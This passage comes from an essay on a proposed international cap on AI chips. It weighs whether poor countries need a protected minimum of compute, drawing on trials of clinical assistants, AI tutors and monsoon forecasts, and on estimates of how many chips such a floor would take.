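Controls on which models people may run create a different difficulty. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a clinic that runs an approved model takes nothing from another clinic except time on the chips. But the clinic loses its assistant if its model is not approved, or if inspectors can't establish what its chips are doing, because under the draft, chips in large clusters must then stay switched off. In the second case, poor countries would be short of inspectors and suitable monitoring equipment, and they might well wait longest for both.

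States outside the agreement could be even worse off. The draft would deny them chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop them from renting chips in member states or using AI models over the internet. That would threaten the floor for everyone living in those states, regardless of their need or how harmless their use is.

### How the memory shortage affected cheap phones

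The market for memory chips in 2026 shows how poor buyers can fare when supply falls behind what rich buyers want, although no cap caused the shortage. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, traces it to AI data centres, whose demand for memory outstripped supply and raised prices sharply. Phones also need memory, so phone makers had to compete with the data centres for it.

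Memory makes up a large part of the cost of making a cheap phone. *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Omdia for early 2026, when memory accounted for almost 60 percent of component costs in phones priced below $400 and more than 64 percent in phones below $99. If memory then doubled in price and nothing else changed, the components of a phone in the cheapest group would cost about 64 percent more, and the buyers of these phones are the least able to pay the difference.

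Phone makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025. IDC expects them to ship only about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). It expects total phone shipments to fall by much less, dropping 14 percent in 2026 and a further 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

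Those percentages imply that makers shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025, including roughly 735 million priced at $200 or more. The forecast for 2027 puts about 773 million in that range. On these figures, phones under $200 account for the entire decline, while shipments of more expensive phones grow slightly. The $200 cutoff exaggerates the contrast, because a phone that rises from $180 to $230 moves into the more expensive group even if the same person still buys it. Even so, makers would ship about 315 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025.

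The losses also differed between regions. Africa's shipments fell 12 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research data reported in *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market* (Davison, 2026). An earlier IDC forecast, reported by the trade magazine Circuits Assembly, had shipments falling over the year by 20.6 percent in the Middle East and Africa and by 10.5 percent in China. In May, Popal (2026), an analyst at IDC, expected Apple and Samsung to gain market share while small brands that sell cheap phones in emerging markets shrank or closed. Popal also expected phones under $100, of which makers shipped more than 170 million in 2025, to remain unprofitable even after the shortage eases in 2028.

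Data-centre buyers priced poor people out of phones by paying more for memory, though none of them set out to do so. High prices should eventually bring more supply, but a cap on chip production would deliberately prevent that, and the bidding could go on for as long as the cap lasted. Renting chips abroad would not avoid the problem, because scarce chips are expensive to rent as well as to buy. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on language models, cites social scientists who object that southern countries already rent compute at premium prices.

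The shortage shows which buyers lose out when a market rations a scarce component, but not how badly a health ministry would do under a cap on chips. Millions of households have to buy their own phones, whereas one ministry or donor can buy compute for a whole country, and might need so little that it could afford a high price. The shortage could still affect the ministry directly if nurses consult the clinical assistant on cheap phones.

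### Inspection in return for permission

The vaccine laboratory's case is still unresolved, because ranking by need would protect its work and ranking by danger would restrict it. A compromise would be to give the laboratory a qualified permission, like that of Feinberg's backpacker, who may break into the cabin but owes its owner compensation. The laboratory could run its model but would have to let outsiders inspect which model it runs and what it asks the model to do. It would owe this inspection to everyone its work puts at risk, including its own neighbours.

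Scher and colleagues propose a similar exchange for AI chips in general. A country may keep using its chips as long as inspectors can verify that the use does not endanger the world. They compare this to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a state without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if inspectors confirm that the material is for peaceful use. They present the arrangement as an incentive for countries to join. It is natural to go further and treat inspection as a moral duty, because the people who bear the risk did not choose it and gain little or nothing from the laboratory's work.

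The idea needs some adjustment to fit compute. The backpacker's permission does not depend on paying, but a laboratory should not have the same freedom with a model that could help start a pandemic, because compensation afterwards would be nearly worthless. Inspection is useful mainly because it makes the harm less likely, so it has to happen before or during the use. A laboratory that refuses inspection should lose its permission, which makes the permission conditional and therefore stricter than a qualified permission.

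The original, looser form suits emergencies. If people are already dying and inspectors are two days away, the laboratory might start work and give them complete records when they arrive. For a model that could cause a global catastrophe, even inspection in advance might not be enough. The right to a minimum would then have to give way, as Duus-Otterstrom accepts for emissions that would push the climate past a tipping point.

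Poverty also has a different effect here. It cancels the backpacker's debt, but a poor laboratory's model is just as dangerous as a rich one's, so poverty can excuse the laboratory from paying for inspectors but not from inspection. The draft treaty sensibly has the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would bear the cost at first.

The host country would also face other burdens. A state with a cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents must update its register of chips at least every 90 days, and inspectors may need to be able to reach the site from an international airport within 12 hours. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the technical body's staff must have supervised access to all the training data. For a health ministry, this data could include patients' records. The draft requires protection against copying and logs of who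 sees the data, but a ministry could reasonably want to remove patients' names first.

If danger is the reason for inspection, the strictest inspections should apply to whoever runs the most dangerous systems. But the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, and a military data centre is much more likely to qualify than a vaccine laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement might suffer if states see such differences as unfair. A poor country that opens its laboratory while a great power restricts access to its own sites would have a legitimate complaint, but not a good reason to refuse inspection, since the unfairness would not change the risk to its neighbours.

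### Whether a rule based on risk would be enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that Shue's distinction adds nothing to a rule based on risk. The cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so it should restrict whatever makes one more likely and leave everything else alone. The tutoring model and the entertainment video would then both be legal because they are safe, and nobody would have to show that they needed either. The draft by Scher and colleagues already permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

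On this view, need would not justify dangerous uses either. A model that could kill millions of people is just as dangerous when a hospital wants it, and the hospital's patients would be among the victims. If inspection makes the model safe enough to run, it should be legal for everyone who accepts inspection. Otherwise it should be illegal for everyone. A separate category for needs would mainly create work for officials, who would have to decide what a decent life requires, and it would tempt developers to present risky projects as medicine.

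The sceptic can also deny that the cap causes the shortage of compute in poor countries. Those countries had almost no compute before any cap, and aid could address the causes without a new theory of who is entitled to chips.

If the cap limits only training runs, the case against a subsistence floor is nearly conclusive, because the floor would protect very little. Anyone who wants poor countries to have more compute under such a cap has a good argument for aid but a weak objection to the cap itself.

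The case is much weaker against a limit on chips. Suppose the permitted supply is only enough for half of the safe uses that people want. The clinic, the school and the video studio all pass the risk test, so a rule based on risk gives no way to choose between them. Either someone decides on other grounds, or the chips go to the highest bidder. The draft treaty leaves this open, because it presumes approval for any sale of AI chips between members, whatever the buyer wants them for. Poverty may explain why the clinic has no chips at the start, but the cap would be part of the reason it still couldn't get them later, when factories would otherwise have made more.

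The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade rights until they were in their most efficient use, whoever held them first. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that bargaining over AI compute is costly, so the initial allocation affects efficiency as well as fairness. It adds that markets favour uses whose value is known in advance, such as routine commercial services, over uncertain ones such as research. This shows that the choice of allocation rule matters, but not that the rule should favour the poor, because the argument is about research that might turn out to be valuable.

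Sastry and colleagues likewise treat allocation as separate from enforcing prohibitions, and they list redistribution between countries among its possible uses, though they do not all endorse it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) presents an economic model of access to scarce goods and warns that applying it without measuring needs, market power or historical disadvantage could legitimise harmful allocations. These works leave open which principle should guide allocation, and Shue's distinction supplies one. When there are too few chips for all the uses judged safe enough to allow, those that meet the greatest need come first.

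Need also matters when negotiators decide how strict the rules on risk should be. Scher and colleagues say the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Negotiators could not choose between these limits by looking at risk alone, because a lower limit would always look safer. They would have to weigh the reduction in risk against what people would lose, and a clinic that had to shut down its AI assistant would lose more than a hobbyist who gave up the same number of chips.

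## Whether health, education and public services need AI compute

A protected minimum of compute makes sense only if people need what the compute provides. Shue didn't have to prove this for emissions, because a family plainly needs the rice it grows. It is much less clear that clinical assistants make patients healthier or that chatbots teach children English. If they don't, the compute they use fails the first condition for subsistence compute, which is that it serves a vital interest.

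The second condition is that no reasonable alternative would use less compute. Field trials rarely test this directly. Most compare people who have an AI system with people who have nothing in its place, so they do not show whether a nurse, a textbook or a smaller model on a phone would have done just as well.

### Clinical assistants in Kenya and Nigeria

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, 2026). In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask.

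Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has given its clinical officers an assistant called AI Consult, which sends their notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as they type. A green light means the model has found no problem, a yellow light comes with advice, and a red light comes with a warning the officer must read before continuing. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but AI Consult showed a yellow box with advice to check his heart. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

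*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of the tool, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. When Penda phoned the patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI.

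Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether the assistant improved patients' outcomes. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. The AI group saw more of its patients at some clinics than at others, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant. The plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. At best, the assistant prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients.

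Failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, one of the trial's researchers told the American broadcaster NPR. The effect may also be larger elsewhere, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, which most public clinics don't do. Clinicians also fully followed only about a fifth of a sample of red warnings, though experts rated 92 percent of the sample as safe and appropriate.

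A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives more reason for doubt. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two clinics draft care plans for 660 patients and revise them after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined each patient separately and later compared the two plans, usually without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the number of infections and other conditions detected.

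This weakens the Penda findings about errors, since the reviewers there also worked from notes. A model can make notes more complete and consistent without having the information the health worker missed. The Kano study is also limited, because its health workers drafted plans without treating anyone and would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician. Newer models may also do better than those used in either country. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physicians had recorded, its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

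Before it had a language model, Penda used decision trees, which need almost no compute. It built them into its medical records in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent, although other quality work at Penda contributed. Korom and colleagues report that the trees were too narrow for the variety of cases a clinician meets and left large gaps in history taking and diagnosis. A language model might therefore be necessary for unusual cases, such as the boy's heart, but a ministry that has neither should probably start with decision trees.

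A doctor would be better still. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one physician to a Nigerian public clinic significantly improved patient outcomes. No language model in the trials described here has matched that improvement. But a country with too few doctors cannot quickly send one to every clinic, so a doctor is not yet a reasonable alternative for most rural clinics.

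The clinics do not need the strongest model. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason for longer before answering, because advice was of little use if it arrived after the clinician had spoken to the patient. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) describes developers in poorer countries who build small models for particular tasks. One such model, InkubaLM, handles Swahili, Hausa and other African languages and can do much of its work on local devices. A trial could show whether a model of that size can replace GPT-4o in a clinic, and the result would determine how much of the assistant's compute counts as subsistence.

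### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

AI tutoring has better evidence of benefit than AI clinical assistance, but it also has better alternatives. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) held a lottery for places in after-school English sessions among pupils who had signed up at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The pupils, aged about 15, worked in pairs in their schools' computer labs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task. After six weeks, pupils who got a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. They also did better in the school's own end-of-term exam, which covered material the sessions had not.

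Only 64 percent of the tutored group and 50 percent of the comparison group took the final test. The effect remained positive when the researchers allowed for this uneven dropout, but leaving out the largest school halved the gain on the overall test to 0.16 standard deviations.

The more serious difficulty for the need test is that the comparison group had no extra sessions, while the tutored pupils were offered 18 additional hours of supervised English. An after-school class with a textbook might have achieved some of the same gain. A trial in Sierra Leone partly addresses this problem. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms and asked teachers in half the classrooms to use Google's chatbot in every second maths lesson, in place of ordinary teaching. After about two months, their pupils were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others. The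 true effect could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice as large. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm set and administered the exams.

Chatbots can help pupils learn, at least when a teacher plans the lesson. Without a teacher, pupils may barely use them. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), a report on two trials of a reading platform in elementary schools, found that nearly half of the children who worked alone never opened it, even during time set aside for it. It also found that children used the platform more when an in-person tutor only encouraged them, though their use stayed low. Pupils who rely too heavily on a language model can even end up learning less, according to a Turkish experiment that De Simone and colleagues cite.

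The strongest alternative to large language models in teaching is older software. According to De Simone and colleagues' review, an after-school programme in India used software that adjusts exercises to each pupil without a large language model, and produced gains of 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months. Several countries have also had success with Teaching at the Right Level, which groups children by what they can already do and can use volunteers as teachers. Both would count as lower-compute alternatives.

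It is less clear whether they are reasonable alternatives. Adaptive software needs thousands of prepared exercises and often a licence fee for each pupil, while a general chatbot needs neither. Teaching at the Right Level needs a lot of labour, and sub-Saharan Africa is short of teachers, especially in secondary schools. *Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor in Ghana* (2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that works through a phone messaging app, as an affordable form of support for pupils who have no personal tutor. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that over eight months, pupils who used Rori improved by 5.1 points on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1, though a quarter of the pupils dropped out. A school where one teacher faces ninety teenagers would have a better claim to compute for tutoring than a school with volunteers and exercise books, whose claim would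 be weak.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

A farmer who plants at the first rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so knowing when the continuous rains will start protects a family's food and income. In 2025 the Indian government texted about 38 million farmers local forecasts of when these rains would start, two to four weeks ahead.

AI forecasting is unusual because it reduces the compute needed for the task. Conventional weather models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, who built the Indian system, note in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) that AI weather models match or beat conventional ones with a fraction of the compute. One forecast can also serve every farmer in a district, while an AI tutor or clinical assistant has to compute a new answer for each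 user.

A statistical model that uses only past onset dates and the fact that the rains have not yet come needs even less compute. For a region around 18 degrees north, where the rains usually start earlier, the historical average alone gives a 9 percent chance of onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains have not started by then, the statistical model raises this to 42 percent. At longer lead times, the statistical model did better than an AI model's unadjusted forecasts. Aitken and colleagues designed it to imitate what an experienced farmer would expect, so its forecasts alone would give that farmer little new information. They combined it with two AI models, and the combination did about 15 percent better than the statistical model alone on a measure of forecast error one week ahead, with smaller gains up to four weeks ahead.

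The evidence that farmers benefit is less direct. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive an early forecast of the monsoon, insurance or neither. Farmers with the forecast changed how much land they planted, which crops they chose and how much they spent. When the forecast predicted a longer season than farmers had expected, they invested 34 percent more before the harvest, according to a review by the Innovation Commission (2025). The forecast came from a German research institute, according to J-PAL, and not from the system the government used in 2025. In a Maharashtra trial included in the same review, farmers who received weather and market information by text message did not change their behaviour.

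For the 2025 programme, India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation. Some of them might have done so without a forecast, and we can't estimate how many from a survey without a comparison group. The programme had a randomised element in the state of Odisha, but PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a comparison between farmers who got voice calls as well as texts and farmers who got only texts. This comparison can measure the effect of adding calls, but not the effect of the forecast itself.

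Aitken and colleagues argue that forecasts should be judged by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by whether harvests grow. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the rain then arrives on time, the harvest is smaller, even though the decision was sensible. A change in decisions shows a benefit on average if farmers understand the forecast correctly. That condition matters when the message is a probability texted to millions of people, and the designers used focus groups to find wording that farmers could follow.

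The saving in compute is also limited because most AI weather models learn from a historical record that conventional models helped to produce, as Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*. Someone still has to run the conventional models on supercomputers, although a country that only wants to use the AI model does not. The record is also poorest where weather stations are few, and at least one leading AI model has so far improved accuracy more in richer regions. A poor country may need more weather stations before it needs more chips.

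### Public services

The evidence for other public services is much weaker. India's Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot for farmers, had answered more than 9.3 million queries in 11 languages by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. People clearly use it, but they might have got the same answers from a telephone line or a printed leaflet.

Governments also promote AI systems that warn of disease outbreaks. Mozaffari and colleagues find almost no rigorous evidence that these systems improve people's health, and most of the systems use simple statistical methods such as decision trees. So even if the warnings save lives, the systems would justify only a small allocation of AI chips.

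### Which uses pass best

The monsoon forecast comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its benefit is less well measured than tutoring's, but it serves an interest in food and income, and the obvious substitutes either use more compute or give farmers information they already have. The ranking below applies to typical cases, and a particular clinic or school could rank higher or lower.

| Rank | Use | Serves a vital interest? | Alternative with less compute? |
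|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local monsoon forecast | Probably; farmers act on good forecasts | No good one; conventional forecasts use more |
| 2 | Tutoring where teachers are scarce | Yes, if basic education counts; trials found gains | Often: adaptive software or volunteers |
| 3 | Clinical assistant where no doctor is available | Possibly; no trial here proved better health | For common conditions: decision trees |
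| 4 | Government chatbot or outbreak warning | Unproven | Usually: a telephone line or simple statistics |

The order of tutoring and clinical assistance is open to dispute. If vital interests cover only what people need to survive, tutoring would drop out of the ranking, since few people need English lessons to survive. Tutoring deserves its place if vital interests also include what people need for a decent life, because it has been much easier to show that tutoring helps pupils learn than that clinical assistance helps patients recover.

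There is still a good case for protecting the clinical assistant until better evidence arrives. If the trial's central estimate is right, the assistant prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. The harm to sick people from wrongly removing it would outweigh the little compute wasted by wrongly keeping it. This argument applies only to systems that are safe to run, and it gets weaker if a large trial again finds no clear benefit.

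### Whether electricity and staff come first

Someone who runs a rural clinic might find this ranking irrelevant, because the clinic may have no reliable power, no internet connection and nobody who can treat the disease that the model identifies. Brookings reports that only 9 percent of people aged 15 to 24 in 15 African countries have basic computer skills. Mozaffari and colleagues argue similarly that a precise weather forecast does little for a family without a solid house, and that investment in basic public health may achieve far more than better predictions. Compute provides neither food nor shelter, so it seems odd to list it among the requirements of a decent life.

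The last point would also rule out subsistence emissions, since nobody needs carbon dioxide for its own sake. Emissions matter morally because people use energy to cook, keep warm and travel to work, and compute could matter in the same way, as a means. The World Bank calls compute "foundational" for AI, but that doesn't make it foundational for health. Energy has no substitute in many of its uses, such as keeping vaccines cold, whereas people still have other ways to do nearly everything in the ranking above. The comparison with energy shows that compute could become a need of this kind, and the trials suggest that so far it has done so only in some places.

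A government that must choose between a power line and a server should usually build the power line. But a cap only restricts AI use, and prohibiting an AI assistant does not pay for a nurse. Penda paid about four cents per patient for the model, or some $15,000 a year at 1,000 patients a day, excluding software development and training. That is less than $1,000 per clinic, too little to hire a doctor at any of them. Agweyu and colleagues also found that patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

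A right to compute, though, has no practical value yet where there is no electricity. Power cuts and lost connections interrupted the Nigerian tutoring sessions, even though the researchers had picked schools with computer labs. Pupils from better-off homes gained more from the sessions, perhaps because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. A floor that reached only places already equipped to use it would miss many of the people whose poverty justified it. This is a reason to build power lines and train teachers as well. Since a cap may last for decades, it is also a reason to let the floor grow as more clinics and schools are connected.

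### How dependence creates a need

Public services that work without AI today can come to depend on it. Suppose a benefits office, where clerks read applications and decide who gets a pension, starts using a language model to sort and check the applications. The office doesn't replace clerks who retire, and it closes the counters where people used to ask for help. If a global cap removes the model from the list of approved systems some years later, pensioners who once managed without AI could wait months for their money.

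Climate ethicists have described the same process with fossil fuels. In 2014 Christian Baatz pointed out that carbon-intensive development can lock in emissions, as when a city is built around private cars. Shue called such emissions "avoidable necessities" because people do need them, but only as long as their energy system runs on fossil fuel. By the same reasoning, the model in the benefits office now uses subsistence compute. The office is to blame for closing its counters, but a cap that ignored the resulting need would harm the pensioners.

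It is hard to say how quickly clinics become dependent in this way. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the assistant's first response was a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent, which suggests that clinicians learned from the assistant and might keep some of the benefit if they lost it. Agweyu and colleagues worry that long reliance on automated reasoning could instead erode clinicians' skills. Both could be true, for different clinicians or over different periods. The trials measured the effects of giving clinicians an assistant, so they are weak evidence about the effects of taking it away after ten years.

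If depending on AI gives users a claim to compute, they have a reason to become dependent on it. A government that expects a cap could put AI into every office before the treaty takes effect and then call all of it essential. A company that sells the software could do the same. Rich countries would gain most from this. Brookings quotes a Microsoft estimate that about 25 percent of working-age people in the global North already use AI tools, compared with 14 percent in the South. A cap that protected every existing dependence would reward early users, much as a climate treaty based on past emissions would reward early polluters.

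The second condition offers a partial remedy. A rich country can usually afford to hire clerks and reopen counters, so after a year or two it would have a reasonable alternative and its claim would lapse. A poor country might need much longer, or need help. Protection for dependent services could therefore be temporary, and each country could be required to rebuild the alternative by a deadline that reflects what it can afford. Those who created the dependence when they knew a cap was coming should pay for the rebuilding if they can.

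Poor countries also have less control over the AI they depend on. Mozaffari and colleagues warn that these countries may become consumers of models they cannot inspect or adapt. Penda designed its assistant so it could switch to another company's model, which would help if a treaty banned one model but left a comparable one legal. The Nigerian schools used a free product that its owner could change or withdraw at any time, with or without a cap.

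A cautious ministry would keep paper forms and enough trained clerks to run the benefits office by hand. Under a strict reading of the need test, this working alternative would disqualify it from subsistence compute, while a ministry that had carelessly dismissed its clerks would qualify. Negotiators could avoid penalizing the cautious ministry by treating its clerks as an emergency reserve, which is evidence that the office could survive a temporary loss of AI but not that it should have to run without AI permanently.

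## How much compute a floor would take

A ministry that wants its AI clinical assistants and tutors protected under a cap would have to tell negotiators how many chips those services need. Nobody seems to have published that number. A short calculation gives a rough estimate, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 can replace some of its guesses.

### A floor for 50 million people

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses, so a token costs two FLOP per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. The computation a country needs each day is then:

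daily FLOP = people × requests per person × tokens per request × 2 × active parameters

Suppose each of a country's 50 million people makes five requests a day. If a request takes 1,000 tokens, counting the question and the answer, the country uses 250 billion tokens a day. A model with 40 billion active parameters uses 80 billion FLOP per token, so the total is 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

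An H100 has a nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, but chips that answer questions spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and they receive few questions at night. If they average 20 percent of the nominal speed, the country needs about 1,200 H100s. At 2025 prices these would cost about $36 million, or 70 cents for each person served, not including a building, power or staff.

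The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds little compute to a short request but a lot to a long one.

### Comparison with the world's chips

Low- and middle-income countries have roughly 6.5 billion people. At the same rate of use they would need 130 times as much compute, or about 150,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the world's stock at the end of 2025 as 20.2 million "chips", but their figure comes from Epoch AI data that counts H100-equivalents. Another estimate confirms that this is the unit. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by then, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing speed. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so together they equal about 8.5 million H100s. The whole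 stock is then about 21 million H100-equivalents, close to the 20.2 million.

The world floor would therefore take about 0.7 percent of the stock. The true stock may be smaller, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. If it were half as large, the floor would take 1.5 percent. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, more than four times what the floor would need. The floor also equals about one week of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

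### Measured values and the effect of each assumption

The assumed 1,000 tokens per request is probably too low. Epoch AI reports that the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. The input includes instructions and earlier messages, which the model has to process before it answers. OpenRouter's customers may well send longer requests than a farmer would, but a request to a clinical assistant has to include a patient's notes and perhaps the national guidelines.

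The assumed model size was about right. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026, has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. With this size and the measured request length, the formula gives 6,300 H100s.

The assumed speed was too low for new hardware, though. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce 400,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, with about eight input tokens for each output token. Six such racks would meet the country's average demand, and 12 would meet busy-hour demand of twice the average. Twelve racks are equivalent to about 2,200 H100s. The racks are this fast partly because they use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, and partly because a small model can draft several tokens at once for the large one to check. Better hardware therefore offsets most of the increase in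 the estimate caused by longer requests.

The table below returns to the original case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the original case | H100s for 50 million people | H100s for 6.5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 150,000 |
| Model with 4 billion active parameters | 120 | 15,000 |
| Chips at 40 percent of nominal speed | 580 | 75,000 |
| Requests of 6,800 tokens, the measured average | 7,900 | 1 million |
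| Requests of 10,000 tokens, for a model that reasons at length | 12,000 | 1.5 million |
| Requests of 26,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 30,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1 percent of people use as many tokens as Meta's staff | 56,000 | 7.2 million |
| Everyone uses as many tokens as Meta's staff | 5.4 million | 710 million |

The size of the floor depends far more on how many tokens each person uses than on anything else. Using a smaller model can reduce the floor tenfold and keeping chips busier can halve it, but using agents can multiply it by thousands. An agent carries out a task in many steps, and at each step the model processes much of the earlier work again. According to figures Epoch AI cites, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 24 million tokens per employee per day, compared with 5,000 per person in the original case. If everyone in the poorer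 countries used AI at that rate, they would need 35 times the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025. If only one person in a hundred did, they would need more than a third of that stock.

A floor would therefore take little compute if it covered only questions and answers, but could take a great deal if it covered agents. Most agents would not meet the condition that no reasonable alternative uses less compute, since a clerk with a simple chatbot can do much of the same work. Some might meet it, for example in a benefits office that has lost its clerks.

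Five requests a day for every person, including infants, is also only a guess, but it can be checked against the uses that came closest to passing the need test. If people visited a clinic twice a year and the assistant read the notes five times per visit, all the clinics in the country would need about 40 H100s, assuming requests of the measured length. For tutoring, suppose five million secondary pupils worked in pairs for three hours a week, as in the Nigerian trial, and each pair sent a request every three minutes. This would take about 670 H100s if sessions were spread evenly through the week. If every school held its sessions in the same three hours on weekday afternoons, it would take about 3,800, even with the chips working at 40 percent of nominal speed. Monsoon forecasts would add little.

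These estimates put a national floor somewhere between several hundred and several thousand H100s, as long as it does not include many agents.

### Far above the limit for unmonitored sites

A floor of 1,200 chips is more than 70 times the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Sixteen chips would be enough for a district but not for a country, since they would serve about 690,000 people in the original case and only about 100,000 with requests of the measured length.

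A government might scatter its chips over 70 or more buildings, because separate copies of an existing model can run without any connection between them. Inspectors would have trouble telling this from an attempt to hide a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Even 1,000 in one place draw only about a megawatt and need the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. In a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. It would probably also miss a national floor housed in a single undeclared building. The other parties would therefore have good reason to insist that the floor's chips be kept at declared and monitored sites, however harmless their use.

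### The same chips can train a model

Training keeps chips busier than answering questions does, because it can process large batches of text day and night. At 40 percent of nominal speed, the 1,160 chips in the original case would perform about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, in about 25 days.

The run would be even shorter under the reasonable assumption that Scher and colleagues use to estimate the cost of training runs, which is 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of full speed. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so the run would take about ten days. The country also might not have to switch off its clinics' assistants. If the chips can sustain 40 percent of full speed and the services use only 20 percent, the unused half could finish the run in about 50 days while the services continued.

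The hardware protected by a floor could thus also be used for training. All 150,000 chips together could repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4's, in a little over three months. Bringing them together in secret would be hard because they would be spread across a hundred countries, and a single country's share would be far too small for such a run.

Limiting fast connections between chips is one way to separate the capacity to run models from the capacity to train them. Large training runs need these connections across the whole cluster, whereas a service can run many independent copies of a model, each on one rack or less. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit the speed of these connections. A floor of 16 separate racks would be much less useful for training than the same chips in one network, though slower training over weak connections might still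 be possible.

### Falling costs and a rising standard

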